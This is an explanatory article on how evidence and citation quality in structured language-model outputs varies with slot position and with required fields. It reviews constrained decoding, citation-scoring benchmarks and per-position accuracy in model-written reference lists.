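# Measuring evidence quality by slot position in structured model outputs

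## What a slot is, and two ways it could weaken evidence

A large language model is a program that continues text. People increasingly ask for that text in a fixed format, such as a table, a numbered list, a data form or an argument under set headings. Engineers call this structured output. It is useful mainly because other software can read it. A program can pick out the third column of a table far more easily than it can find the same information in an essay. A slot is any place for an entry in the output, such as a list item, a table cell or a field in a form.

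Users who want facts in the slots usually want a source for each one. In an essay, a writer with little evidence on some point can skip it or briefly admit the gap. In a table, the same gap leaves an empty cell, which many formats do not permit.

### A table of six policies

Suppose a city council wants fewer road deaths, and an official asks a model to compare six policies in a table with columns for claim, evidence, source and counterargument. In this hypothetical example, good studies exist for the first four policies, but nobody has properly studied the last two. The numbers below give each slot's position, which is its place in the order the model writes, assuming it fills the table row by row from left to right.

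| Policy | Good study exists? | Claim | Evidence | Source | Counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras | yes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Roundabouts | yes | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Lower speed limits | yes | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Protected cycle lanes | yes | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Reflective school bags | no | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Safety pledge for drivers | no | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

Anyone can write a claim or a counterargument for a safety pledge without a study. The problem is in four of the 24 slots (18, 19, 22 and 23), where a careful researcher would write "no good study found".

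### Earlier slots become context for later ones

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and that token joins the text from which the model computes the next step. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as a product. Leaving aside any reasoning that comes before the answer, the probability of an answer *Y* made of tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₜ₌T, given a prompt *x*, is

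$$P(Y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

where *s* with the subscript "<*t*" stands for all the tokens already written. When the model reaches slot 3, the source for speed cameras, its context holds the request and two finished cells. At slot 19 the context holds the request and eighteen finished cells, right or wrong. The traffic runs one way, because the model does not normally go back to repair slot 3 after writing slot 19. (A model that reasons at length before answering may draft the whole table first, so that even slot 1 has something behind it.)

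Good early rows might help later ones, for instance by settling what counts as a death or over what period deaths are counted, and bad ones might harm them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a "self-conditioning" effect, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, although the Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show it. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports an experiment that altered the correctness of a model's earlier text and found that later correctness depended on the correctness of that text, not only on length. Earlier rows could also affect later ones through their format. Four rows that each end with an author, a year and a journal set a pattern, and the most likely continuation in a fifth may simply be another author, year and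 journal.

### Schemas, required fields and constrained decoding

Software that reads a model's output often expects JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. For example, a field named "source" might have a title as its value. A JSON schema specifies which fields an output may contain and what may go in them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, is drafting a formal specification, *JSON Schema* (2026), which defines schemas as JSON documents that "describe and constrain other JSON documents".

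According to JSON Schema's *object* reference page, fields are optional unless the schema lists them under the keyword "required". An output that lacks a required field is invalid. The model can't always write null, the JSON value for "nothing here", instead. Null is different from a missing field, and it is invalid where the schema requires a string (text). The keyword "minItems" sets the minimum number of entries in a list. The official's schema might set a minimum of six policies and mark all four fields of each policy as required strings. All 24 slots would then be required, meaning that the model may not leave any of them empty.

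Commercial services do not all keep the standard's defaults. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide tells developers to mark every field as required and to imitate an optional field by allowing null as an alternative to the usual type. Null then serves as an escape value, a permitted entry that the model can give instead of filling the slot. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide allows optional fields but supports a minimum list length of only 0 or 1. To force six rows there, a developer would have to give each policy its own required field.

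These services enforce the schema while the model is writing, a method called constrained decoding. *ExtractBench* (2026) explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each compile the schema into a grammar, which restricts the tokens available at every step. The software sets the probability of every token that does not fit the grammar to zero and scales up the rest so they sum to one.

As a hypothetical example, a model about to begin slot 19, the source for reflective school bags, might assign 60% probability to null, 30% to the quotation mark that opens a string, and 10% to tokens that would break the format. If the schema requires a string, only the quotation mark is allowed, so its probability rises from 30% to 100%. The model must then continue from that quotation mark, in a column where the last four entries were real publications.

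Constrained decoding need not do damage. Nguyen and colleagues prove that it cannot lower the chance of a correct answer, provided that the prompt and any prior reasoning stay the same and that the correct answer fits the format. Write *Y*\* for the correct answer and *Z*ₜ for the share of probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at step *t* on the way to it. Under the constraint the chance of writing *Y*\* becomes

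$$P_C(Y^* \mid x) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

No *Z*ₜ is larger than 1, so the fraction is at least as large as *P*(*Y*\*). But the proof requires the constraint to allow the correct answer, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the guarantee can fail when it doesn't. If the only correct entry for slot 19 is null and the schema forbids null, the chance of a correct entry is zero, however high a probability the model assigned to null before the constraint was applied.

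A required string field still lets the model write "no good study found", so the official's schema permits an honest table. A field that accepts only "strong", "moderate" or "weak" evidence leaves no room for that disclaimer. Usman (2026) makes the same distinction between free text and closed menus in *PhantomFill*. If a model invents a source in a field that would have accepted a disclaimer, the grammar is not the only cause.

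Part of the pressure may come from the demand appearing in the model's prompt. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, separate the effect of the prompt from that of enforcement by sending models the same prompt, with the minimum count visible in the schema, and switching only the enforcement on or off. Users of a commercial service often cannot do this. Anthropic's service, for example, automatically adds an instruction about the expected format whenever a developer turns on structured outputs, so the enforced schema arrives with a written request to follow it. OpenAI's guide describes the combined effect, warning that the model always tries to fit the schema, which can lead to hallucinations (statements without basis) when the input is unrelated to it.

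### Two hypotheses that one table cannot separate

Suppose the official checks the finished table and finds sound sources in rows one to four and worthless ones in rows five and six. One explanation is that evidence gets worse as the output goes on. This would be a position effect, which is the change in evidence quality caused by placing a slot later while keeping its content and whether it is required the same. Another explanation is that the format required entries where there was nothing to enter. This would be an obligation effect, which is the change in evidence quality caused by making a slot required while keeping its content and position the same. Either effect could occur without the other, and both could affect the same cell.

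The official cannot use this table to separate the effect of position from the effect of obligation, because the fifth and sixth rows are both late and forced. Barali and Paudel count the forced slots in a list as *k* − *n*, where *k* is the number of items requested and *n* is the number of true items available. With rows as the items, the council's table has 6 − 4 = 2 forced slots. Comparing row one with row six varies position and the amount of available evidence, but not obligation, because all six rows are equally required. To observe an obligation effect, the official needs a second table in which the same rows may stay empty.

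Some changes to the request would pull the explanations apart:

| Change to the request | If only position matters | If only obligation matters |
|---|---|---|
| Put school bags and the pledge first, all slots still required | Quality falls towards the end, now among well-studied policies | Bad entries move to the top with the two unstudied policies |
| Keep the order, but permit "no good study found" | Bad entries remain in the late rows | Bad entries give way to honest blanks |
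| Ask for each policy in a separate request, all slots still required | Quality evens out between policies of equal difficulty | Bad entries remain for the two unstudied policies |

The cause of the weak evidence in these rows affects which fix will work. A council that blames position will split its table into six short requests, but if obligation was the cause, two of those requests will still return invented sources.

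Even a deliberate test can accidentally change both whether the model must fill a slot and where that slot sits. OpenAI's service writes fields in the order in which the schema lists them, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announces the same behaviour for its models from Gemini 2.5 onwards, so the author of the schema decides each slot's position there. Anthropic's service writes all required fields first and the optional ones after them. Suppose an experimenter makes only the evidence field optional, to test the effect of letting the model skip it. The order within each row changes from claim, evidence, source, counterargument to claim, source, counterargument, evidence, so the model now names a source before it has written any finding for that source to support. Any difference in quality could come from the option to skip the field or from its new position. Keeping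 every field required and changing only whether null is allowed avoids the problem, and Anthropic recommends marking all fields as required where order matters.

### Place in the output and place in the input

Researchers also use "position" to mean where a document sits among those a user gives a model. Models have sometimes overlooked documents in the middle, a failure known as "lost in the middle". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested for this by giving models 20 documents, only one of which held the answer, and placing that one at five different positions. They define a model's bias as the gap between its best and worst scores across those positions. They report that the gap is now small in large models and almost absent in models that reason before answering.

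That experiment moves the evidence within the input while keeping the answer's position fixed. A position effect, as used above, depends on where the model is in its own output. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, which examines where errors fall in a long summary. The input and output positions can still coincide. If the official pastes in several reports and the model works through them in order, the last row will draw on the last report, so an error in reading the reports will look like an error in writing the table. Shuffling the reports while keeping the rows in place would distinguish the two.

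### Citing from memory and citing retrieved pages

What a bad entry looks like depends on where the model gets its sources. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, divides the field on this basis. In parametric attribution, the model cites from memory, using what training stored in its numerical parameters. In non-parametric attribution, it uses outside sources, which the user may paste into the prompt or a search system may fetch before, during or after the writing.

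In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested what models could cite from memory. They asked for 5, 10 or 15 references on a topic, without search, using a JSON schema with five fields per reference: title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). Accuracy was highest for the first two references. Position itself may not be the cause, since a model may well list the works it knows best first, leaving harder content for the later slots.

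When a system uses retrieval, an investigator can check whether the pages it fetched contained anything suitable for slot 19. A system that searches first can discover that there is nothing on school bags before it writes row five. If it writes the claim first, it then searches for a page to cite, and a search engine will nearly always return one, whether or not it supports the claim.

### Filler

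Filler is an entry that is written to complete the format and adds no sound evidence. It could take two forms in the council's table. For the safety pledge, the model might cite a trial that never took place, giving a plausible-sounding journal, named authors and a 14% fall in deaths. Or it might accurately report figures from a genuine survey of how many drivers admit to speeding, even though the survey has no bearing on whether signing a pledge makes anyone drive more slowly.

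Barali and Paudel give a small real example of the second form, which they call grounded padding. They gave Qwen3.5-9B an email containing one request, about how to divide someone's working time for a cost allocation, and a schema that required at least three. The model returned three items, all taken from the email: the request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

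Barali and Paudel argue that the instruction to list the requests should take precedence over the schema's minimum of three, because the instruction is about the email at hand, whereas someone wrote the schema for a whole pipeline before seeing any email. They add that if the minimum took precedence, any filler would count as correct, including invented entries. By their standard, a good output lists the one request and stops, or marks the remaining places as empty. The council's equivalent is a table with four sourced rows and two marked as empty. That table would also be safer to check by machine, because a program that only looks up whether each source exists would reject the invented trial in the padded version but accept the speeding survey.

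## What makes a citation good, and how benchmarks score it

A program that only checks whether sources exist would reject a made-up trial of safety pledges but accept a real survey that is irrelevant to them. So whether evidence appears to get worse in later or required slots depends on which faults the score can detect.

### Four qualities of a citation

Existence means that the cited source is real and its details (title, authors, year, link) are correct. Support means that the source backs the statement that cites it. Relevance means that the source or entry bears on the question; an entry can be real and accurately reported but still irrelevant. Source reliability is how much the source itself can be trusted, regardless of how accurately the writer quotes it.

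The table below applies these to five entries a model might write when the council asks which policies reduce road deaths. All the sources are hypothetical.

| Entry | Existence | Support | Relevance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Speed cameras cut deaths near the camera by a fifth", citing a careful review of 30 studies that gives this figure | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same claim and review, but with the wrong first author and a dead link | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
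| "Speed cameras cut deaths near the camera by half", citing the same review correctly | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| "Most residents approve of speed cameras", citing a sound national poll that found this | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| "Speed cameras cut deaths near the camera by a fifth", citing a manufacturer's brochure that gives the figure without any data | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |

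The second entry fails only on existence, because the review is real and only its details are wrong. A wholly invented source also fails on support, because it has no content that could back the claim. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of each. One AI-written report credited a training method to "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" and linked to a paper that does describe the method but has no author called Kulkarni. Another cited a plausible link to a page that does not exist for a claim about counting bus passengers.

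Software can partly check whether cited sources exist by following their links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answer to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the links did not work. Rao and colleagues then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, where a copy would show that the page had once existed. They counted dead links with no archived copy as hallucinated, and these made up 3% to 13% of all links. Some of these may have pointed to real pages that the archive never saved, and a citation with a working link can still name the wrong author.

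Dead links are also fairly easy to repair. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links before they answered, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

### Recall and precision

Most methods of scoring support derive from the "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) standard, which Rashkin and colleagues published in 2023. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) summarises the standard as requiring that "according to *E*, *s*" be true, where *s* is the statement and *E* is the cited evidence. This tests whether the evidence supports the statement, without checking whether the evidence is correct. For example, "According to the manufacturer's brochure, speed cameras cut deaths by a fifth" is true if the brochure makes that claim, even if the claim is wrong.

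Automatic versions make this judgment with a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. The function φ(*C*, *s*) equals 1 if the cited passages *C* together support the statement *s*, and 0 otherwise.

Gao and colleagues built two scores on this judgment in ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations. Citation recall is φ(*C*, *s*) itself, so a statement scores 1 if its citations together support it. Citation precision is the share of citations that earn credit. If recall is 0, no citation earns any. If recall is 1, a citation *c* loses its credit when

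$$\phi(\{c\}, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

that is, when *c* cannot support the statement alone and the other citations can support it without *c*.

Suppose a model writes "Speed cameras cut serious collisions by a fifth in towns and by a tenth on motorways" and cites three passages. Passage A contains the figure for towns, passage B contains the figure for motorways, and passage C explains how a camera measures speed. Together they support the whole statement, so recall is 1. Neither A nor B is enough alone, but removing either one leaves part of the statement unsupported, so both count towards precision. C does not support the statement, and A and B fully support it without C, so C does not count and precision is 2/3.

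Other sets of citations for the same statement give these scores:

| Citations | Recall | Precision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0 | 0 | Nothing supports the motorway figure |
| A, B and D, a review containing both figures | 1 | 1/3 | D is enough alone, so A and B lose their credit |
| D and two reprints of D | 1 | 1 | Each is enough alone |

Some of these scores are odd. Replacing the useless passage C with the best available source halves precision, but citing one review three times gets a full score. Passage A gets no credit in the first row, although a reader could use it to check half the statement.

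In a table with one source per row, such as the council's, the two scores are always equal. Both are 1 if the citation supports its statement and 0 if it doesn't. The scores can differ when a form requires several sources per claim, because a model can add irrelevant sources without lowering its recall.

A citation can also score low because the answer itself is unsupported. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish citation failure, where the answer is valid but the cited evidence is incomplete, from response failure, where no combination of the available documents supports the answer. In their example, a question asks for the date of a coup in the capital of the DR Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another dates a coup there to 28 March 2004. Answering "28 March 2004" and citing only the second document is a citation failure, while answering "1960" is a response failure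 whatever the model cites. To isolate citation failure, Buchmann and Gurevych scored citations only on questions that the model had answered correctly. By this measure, GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the necessary documents on a set of questions that take two to four steps of reasoning, compared with 80.2% over all questions.

A required slot tends to produce response failure when there is no evidence to fill it. For example, if the model claims that reflective school bags cut deaths by 10%, and nobody has studied the matter, no source it picks can support the claim. Poor support in that slot is therefore weak evidence that the model cites carelessly.

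### Comparing a citation with the alternatives

ALCE's scores depend only on the passages the model cited. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge also needs to see the passages the model could have cited instead. In one of their examples, a model explains inertia and cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script supports the sentence, so recall is perfect, but a physics book would have been a better source.

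Xu and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models, all from 2024. Each model had received a question and ten retrieved passages. Annotators saw all ten, went through the answer sentence by sentence, and deleted or added citations until they were satisfied, giving a reason each time. Four of the reasons correspond to distinct faults:

| Fault | What the annotator found | Share of all decisions |
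|---|---|---|
| Misleading | The citation is irrelevant to the sentence | 6.9% |
| Substandard | The citation is relevant, but another passage is more helpful | 1.3% |
| Redundant | Other citations already contain enough evidence | 4.5% |
| Missing | The sentence lacks a citation for something it needs | 11.3% |

Annotators left 67.8% of citations unchanged. In most of the remaining cases, they added a citation to make an already well-supported sentence more credible. They then rated the original citations for each sentence from 1 to 5, and 62.0% of the ratings were 5.

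The categories identify poor citations that ALCE accepts. The two reprints of the review would count as redundant, and the manufacturer's brochure would count as substandard if the careful review was among the retrieved passages. If the brochure was the only evidence retrieved, the rating would reflect that the model could not have done better. The method therefore helps distinguish a model that chose badly from one that had nothing good to choose from. It needs a record of everything retrieved, which commercial systems often do not show.

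An automatic version of CiteEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, had a correlation of 0.731 with the human ratings of sentences, compared with 0.409 for AIS-style recall. Some of the gain comes from the newer judge, since another recall score that also used GPT-4o reached 0.607.

For required slots, the most useful part of CiteEval may be that it leaves sentences that need no citation out of the score. These include restatements of the question, inferences from earlier sentences, and statements that the documents contain no answer. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier methods either implicitly penalised such sentences or gave them top marks.

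How a benchmark scores blank cells can change how two tables compare. Suppose the council's honest table has four sound sources and two cells that read "no good study found", while a padded table has the same four sources and two pieces of filler. If the benchmark counts the honest blanks as unsupported statements, both tables score 4/6, or 67%. If it excludes blanks, the honest table scores 4/4 and the padded one still scores 4/6. But a model can then also score 100% by leaving hard slots blank even where good studies exist, so a fair test has to count unjustified blanks separately.

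### Scores for cited research reports

Much recent work on citations concerns deep research agents, which are systems that run many web searches and write a long report with links. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese, written with the help of experienced specialists. A language model extracts each statement from a report along with the link it cites, and merges statements that give the same fact from the same page. It then checks whether the cited page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the percentage of statement-link pairs in which the page supports the statement, and "effective citations" is the average number of such supported pairs per task. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) still uses both scores.

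Among the early 2025 agents, Perplexity's had the highest citation accuracy at 90.2%, with 31 effective citations per report. Google's Gemini agent had 81.4% accuracy but 111 effective citations, and OpenAI's had 78.0% accuracy and 41 effective citations. These figures imply roughly 25 unsupported citations in an average Gemini report and three or four in a Perplexity one. The choice between those two agents depends on whether a reader wants more material or less checking.

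Li and colleagues used published survey articles as a standard for relevance as well as support. For each of 100 surveys, they had a model write a prompt to which the survey would be the ideal answer. They told the agents not to cite the survey itself, then compared the agents' references with the survey's own list. In July 2025, 38.5% of the references from OpenAI's agent appeared in the experts' list, compared with 14.5% for Gemini's. The other references may still have been relevant, since experts also leave out good papers. Both agents found under 4% of the experts' references, but OpenAI's cited only about ten works per report and the surveys averaged 153, so it could not have found more than about 6%.

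*ReportBench* also measures how many cited statements match their sources. OpenAI's agent scored 78.9% and Gemini's 72.9%, the reverse of their order in *DeepResearch Bench*, so gaps of this size evidently depend on the tasks and the method. Of the statements OpenAI's agent made without citations, 95.8% were factually correct, according to a vote among models with web access. That figure measures whether statements are true, not whether a source supports them, and a true statement can carry a citation that does not support it. An agent that knows a fact from training and then looks for a link to attach to it could produce this mix of high accuracy and weaker support.

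*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, scores reports with checklists. Its 100 tasks come from requests to the company's own research product, and experts wrote an average of 39.3 criteria for each, of which 4.8 concern citations. Most of these reward a report for citing particular primary documents, such as a company's official filings. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met as a percentage of the maximum. Perplexity's agent came first on citations with 64.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with web search (56.2%), Gemini's agent (51.5%) and OpenAI's o3 agent (45.8%). Perplexity was ranking its own product, although it also sent tasks back for revision when that product scored above 90%, which would tend to lower the product's score.

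A checklist detects irrelevant citations poorly. Tasks have an average of 4.8 citation criteria, and on average fewer than one of these penalises a fault. The penalties can be heavy, but they apply only to faults that an expert foresaw. An agent that cites the expected filings and adds ten irrelevant pages may lose no points on the citation criteria.

The sharpest separation between the qualities comes from Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*. They applied three tests to the citations of 14 models. The first is whether the link works, the second is whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and the third is whether the page supports the specific facts in the claim. A language model judges the second and third. Results for five of the models were:

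| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees the right subject each time will be too confident. The middle test is also weaker than relevance as defined above, because it compares the page only with the claim, not with the user's question. The survey of drivers who admit to speeding would pass, since the claim and the page are both about speeding.

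Comparing these figures with those of Du and colleagues does not show that citations got worse within a year, because the two methods measure different things. If a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, Onweller and colleagues test all four sentences against that source, including any that the model did not mean it to cover. They also count a claim as unsupported when the judge is uncertain. Their sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries they report, because the percentages they give for how often each model produced a cited report (83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, for example) fit 30 queries and cannot come from 130.

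Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, that two models could make before writing. The share of claims with support fell in both:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of links that worked and the share of cited pages that were on topic both stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models become overloaded with material and start to mix up which source contained which fact. That is plausible, but they do not give the number of citations behind each percentage, so the size of GPT-5.4's last drop is uncertain. The experiment changed how much the models had read before writing, and may also have changed how much they wrote, so the result is not a position effect.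 Still, if support turns out to be lower late in long reports, the amount of material in context could be one explanation.

### Scoring the source itself

A source can pass every test so far and still be the manufacturer's brochure. Scores for reliability usually rely on some visible sign of quality, and each sign leaves something out:

| Sign | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Kind of publisher | Good and bad work of the same kind, and experts writing outside their field |
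| Rating of the website | Differences between pages on one site, and sites without a rating |
| Primary or secondary source | Primary documents that serve their author's interests, and reviews that are sounder than any single study |
| Peer review | Errors that reviewers overlooked, and reliable official statistics that never went through it |
| Retraction | Bad papers that no journal has withdrawn yet |

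A primary source for the safety pledge might be an evaluation by the charity that sells the pledge. A retracted paper passes an ordinary existence check because its title, authors and DOI are genuine. Only a search for a retraction notice would reveal the retraction.

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) developed a score of the first type for answers about politics and current events, using standards set by senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals. It classifies each source as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal, and separately flags state-controlled media outlets. Independent experts classified sources fairly consistently, with an agreement coefficient of 0.83 for the kind of source and 0.69 for the flag, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The current version doesn't deduct points for invented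 sources or for sources outside their field, so a fictitious journal article could still receive the credit of a scholarly source. Wilde and colleagues plan to add both deductions. The score also leaves out answers without sources, which raises the same problem as leaving out blanks.

*SourceBench* (2026) evaluates both the individual page and its site. Its criteria include whether the page cites sources for its claims, preferably primary ones, and whether the site has an established reputation. Pages on reputable sites can still lack citations. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) examined health pages that ChatGPT cited. The sites had a high median authority score of 89, but 64.7% of the pages named no author and only 39.2% listed any references.

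Ratings of whole sites give a more favourable picture of AI search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the sites cited in Google's AI summaries averaged 0.732 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for ordinary results on the first page. But the comparison leaves out sites without a rating. The most cited site was YouTube, with 5.5% of citations, and one rating for all of YouTube would not be very useful. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that about 16% of the sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in answers about politics, health and the environment showed evidence of being AI-generated.

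A source's reliability can also depend on its date. In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) treat choosing the correct source among conflicting ones as a separate requirement from whether the source supports the claim. In cryptocurrency, the field they study, a citation to last week's price on a reputable exchange faithfully supports a number that is no longer true.

Scores for the other qualities will not reveal unreliable sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that answers whose sources reviewers had flagged as untrustworthy were no worse in fluency, topicality or scope than other answers from the same web search system. Only the reviewers' overall verdict on whether an answer was fit to publish reflected part of the problem. If a model cites weaker publishers later in a table, a test that measures only whether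 sources exist and support the claims will show no decline.

### What an average hides

Most of these benchmarks reduce all of a system's citations to one or two averages. In a hypothetical example, three models each fill a table of eight source slots many times. The numbers are invented and give the percentage of citations in each slot that support their claims.

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
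|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 77.5 |
| Model B | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Model C | 95 | 95 | 25 | 95 | 95 | 25 | 95 | 95 | 77.5 |

A benchmark that publishes only the last column would rank the three models as equal. But a user of Model A should check the end of the table first, while a user of Model C should first check slots 3 and 6, where perhaps no good study exists. A user of Model B has no reason to check one slot before another.

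The main results of the benchmarks discussed here do not give citation scores by position in the output, which would distinguish these models. *DeepResearch Bench* breaks its results down by system, topic and language, and *ReportBench* by system. *DRACO* adds subject area and type of criterion, and *Cited but Not Verified* adds the number of tool calls.

The closest result is in *CiteEval*, where longer answers had a larger share of sentences missing a necessary citation (a correlation of 0.679 across combinations of model and question set). A decline in citation quality towards the end of long answers would produce this pattern, but so would models that write long answers and cite badly from the start. At least one model, Qwen2.5-7B, did the latter, averaging more than eight sentences per answer and leaving 95% of them without citations.

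Researchers could recover some of the missing figures from existing work. Onweller and colleagues' software records where each claim appears in a report, and Du and colleagues have put the agents' reports online. Sorting the judgments by position would show whether support falls towards the end of a report, but not why, because the agents chose the order of topics.

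## Later items in lists of references and facts

Chen and colleagues sorted errors by position in lists of references that models wrote from memory. They tested nine models with downloadable weights and 8 to 32 billion parameters. The 50 topics were all in computer science, from cryptography to video understanding. For every topic, each model wrote lists of 5, 10 and 15 references in each of eight citation styles. That makes 50 × 8 × (5 + 10 + 15) = 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in all.

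### A step at the third reference

Checking the references took two stages. A program first looked up each one in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, by DOI if the model had given one. Otherwise it searched by title and chose the best match among the top ten results, comparing title, first author and year. It then marked each field right or wrong and rated the whole reference as supported, partial or unsupported.

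Some real papers fail this test because the index lacks them or lists the journal version when the model cited the preprint. GPT-5.4-mini therefore used web search to recheck every reference that had not fully passed. Two experts agreed with the final labels in 93% of a sample of 200. The recheck skipped references that had already passed, so any that passed by mistake were not corrected.

The hallucination rate was lowest for the first two references, rose sharply at the third, and then stayed about level. A reader with a list of fifteen references from one of these models therefore has reason to trust the first two more than the rest, but no reason to trust the fourth more than the fourteenth.

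Chen and colleagues pooled all models and all three request sizes, so positions 1 to 5 include data from every list, while positions 11 to 15 include only the longest ones. If long requests made every reference worse, the pooled rate would rise towards the end for that reason alone. It doesn't rise, which makes the level stretch more convincing. But pooling may hide differences between models, since a step in some and a slope in others could average out to the same shape.

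The style of the references made almost no difference. The eight styles differed by less than 4 percentage points on every field.

### How accurate are the added references?

Longer lists were less accurate on average. The share of correct titles fell in all nine models when the request went from 5 references to 10, and again from 10 to 15. An average over the whole list understates how poor the extra references are, because the good early ones still count towards it. Marginal accuracy is the accuracy of the added items alone. If lists of *m* items have average accuracy *A*ₘ and lists of *n* items have average accuracy *A*ₙ, the added items have accuracy

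$$M = \frac{n A_n - m A_m}{n - m}$$

provided that the first *m* items of the longer list are as accurate as a list of *m* items.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, for example, got 55.2% of titles right in lists of five and 34.4% in lists of fifteen. That is an average of 2.76 correct titles in the short list and 5.16 in the long one, so the ten extra references added 2.40 correct titles, a marginal accuracy of 24%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct went from 45.8% to 40.2%, which implies about 37% for its last ten. The Qwen3 model is therefore the better choice for five references, but Qwen2.5 is more accurate on the ten after those.

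Chen and colleagues also report averages for lists of ten, so the same formula can give separate results for references 6 to 10 and 11 to 15. The table shows the percentage of correct titles. The first column is their measurement, and the other two are calculated with the formula.

| Model | References 1–5 | References 6–10 | References 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
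| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.8 | 41.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 57.1 | 27.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 55.2 | 31.0 | 17.0 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 44.8 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 52.7 | 32.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 39.8 | 16.8 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 45.5 | 33.7 | 28.2 |
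| Average of the nine | 44.7 | 26.5 | 19.1 |

In seven of the nine models, titles in the last five places are worse than those in the five before. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct stays flat, and one of the DeepSeek models improves slightly from a very low base.

The choice of measure could explain part of the conflict. Chen and colleagues also report a total score, which seems to require every field to be right, including authors, the field these models most often get wrong. The total score averages 4.9% in lists of five, and the formula gives 1.9% for references 6 to 10 and 1.8% for references 11 to 15. On that measure accuracy levels off, mostly because it is already close to zero. If the hallucination rate by position also counts a reference as bad whenever one field is wrong, it may level off for the same reason while title accuracy keeps falling.

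The assumption behind the formula may also be false. A model that has to produce fifteen references may plan a different list from the start, for instance by going through subtopics or by working forward from the oldest paper. Its first five would then be less accurate than a list of five, and the formula would wrongly attribute those errors to the added references. The shorter lists seem to have been generated separately, since the paper describes separate requests of three sizes. But one caption describes the scores for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as covering the "first N references of each prompt", which could mean that the shorter lists are the beginnings of longer ones. In that case the assumption holds automatically. Scoring references 1 to 5 inside the lists of fifteen would show whether they are as accurate as the lists of five.

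Topic affected title accuracy more than list length did. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, accuracy ranged from almost 0% on some topics to over 90% on others, while the average over all topics differed by less than 6 percentage points between lists of five and lists of fifteen.

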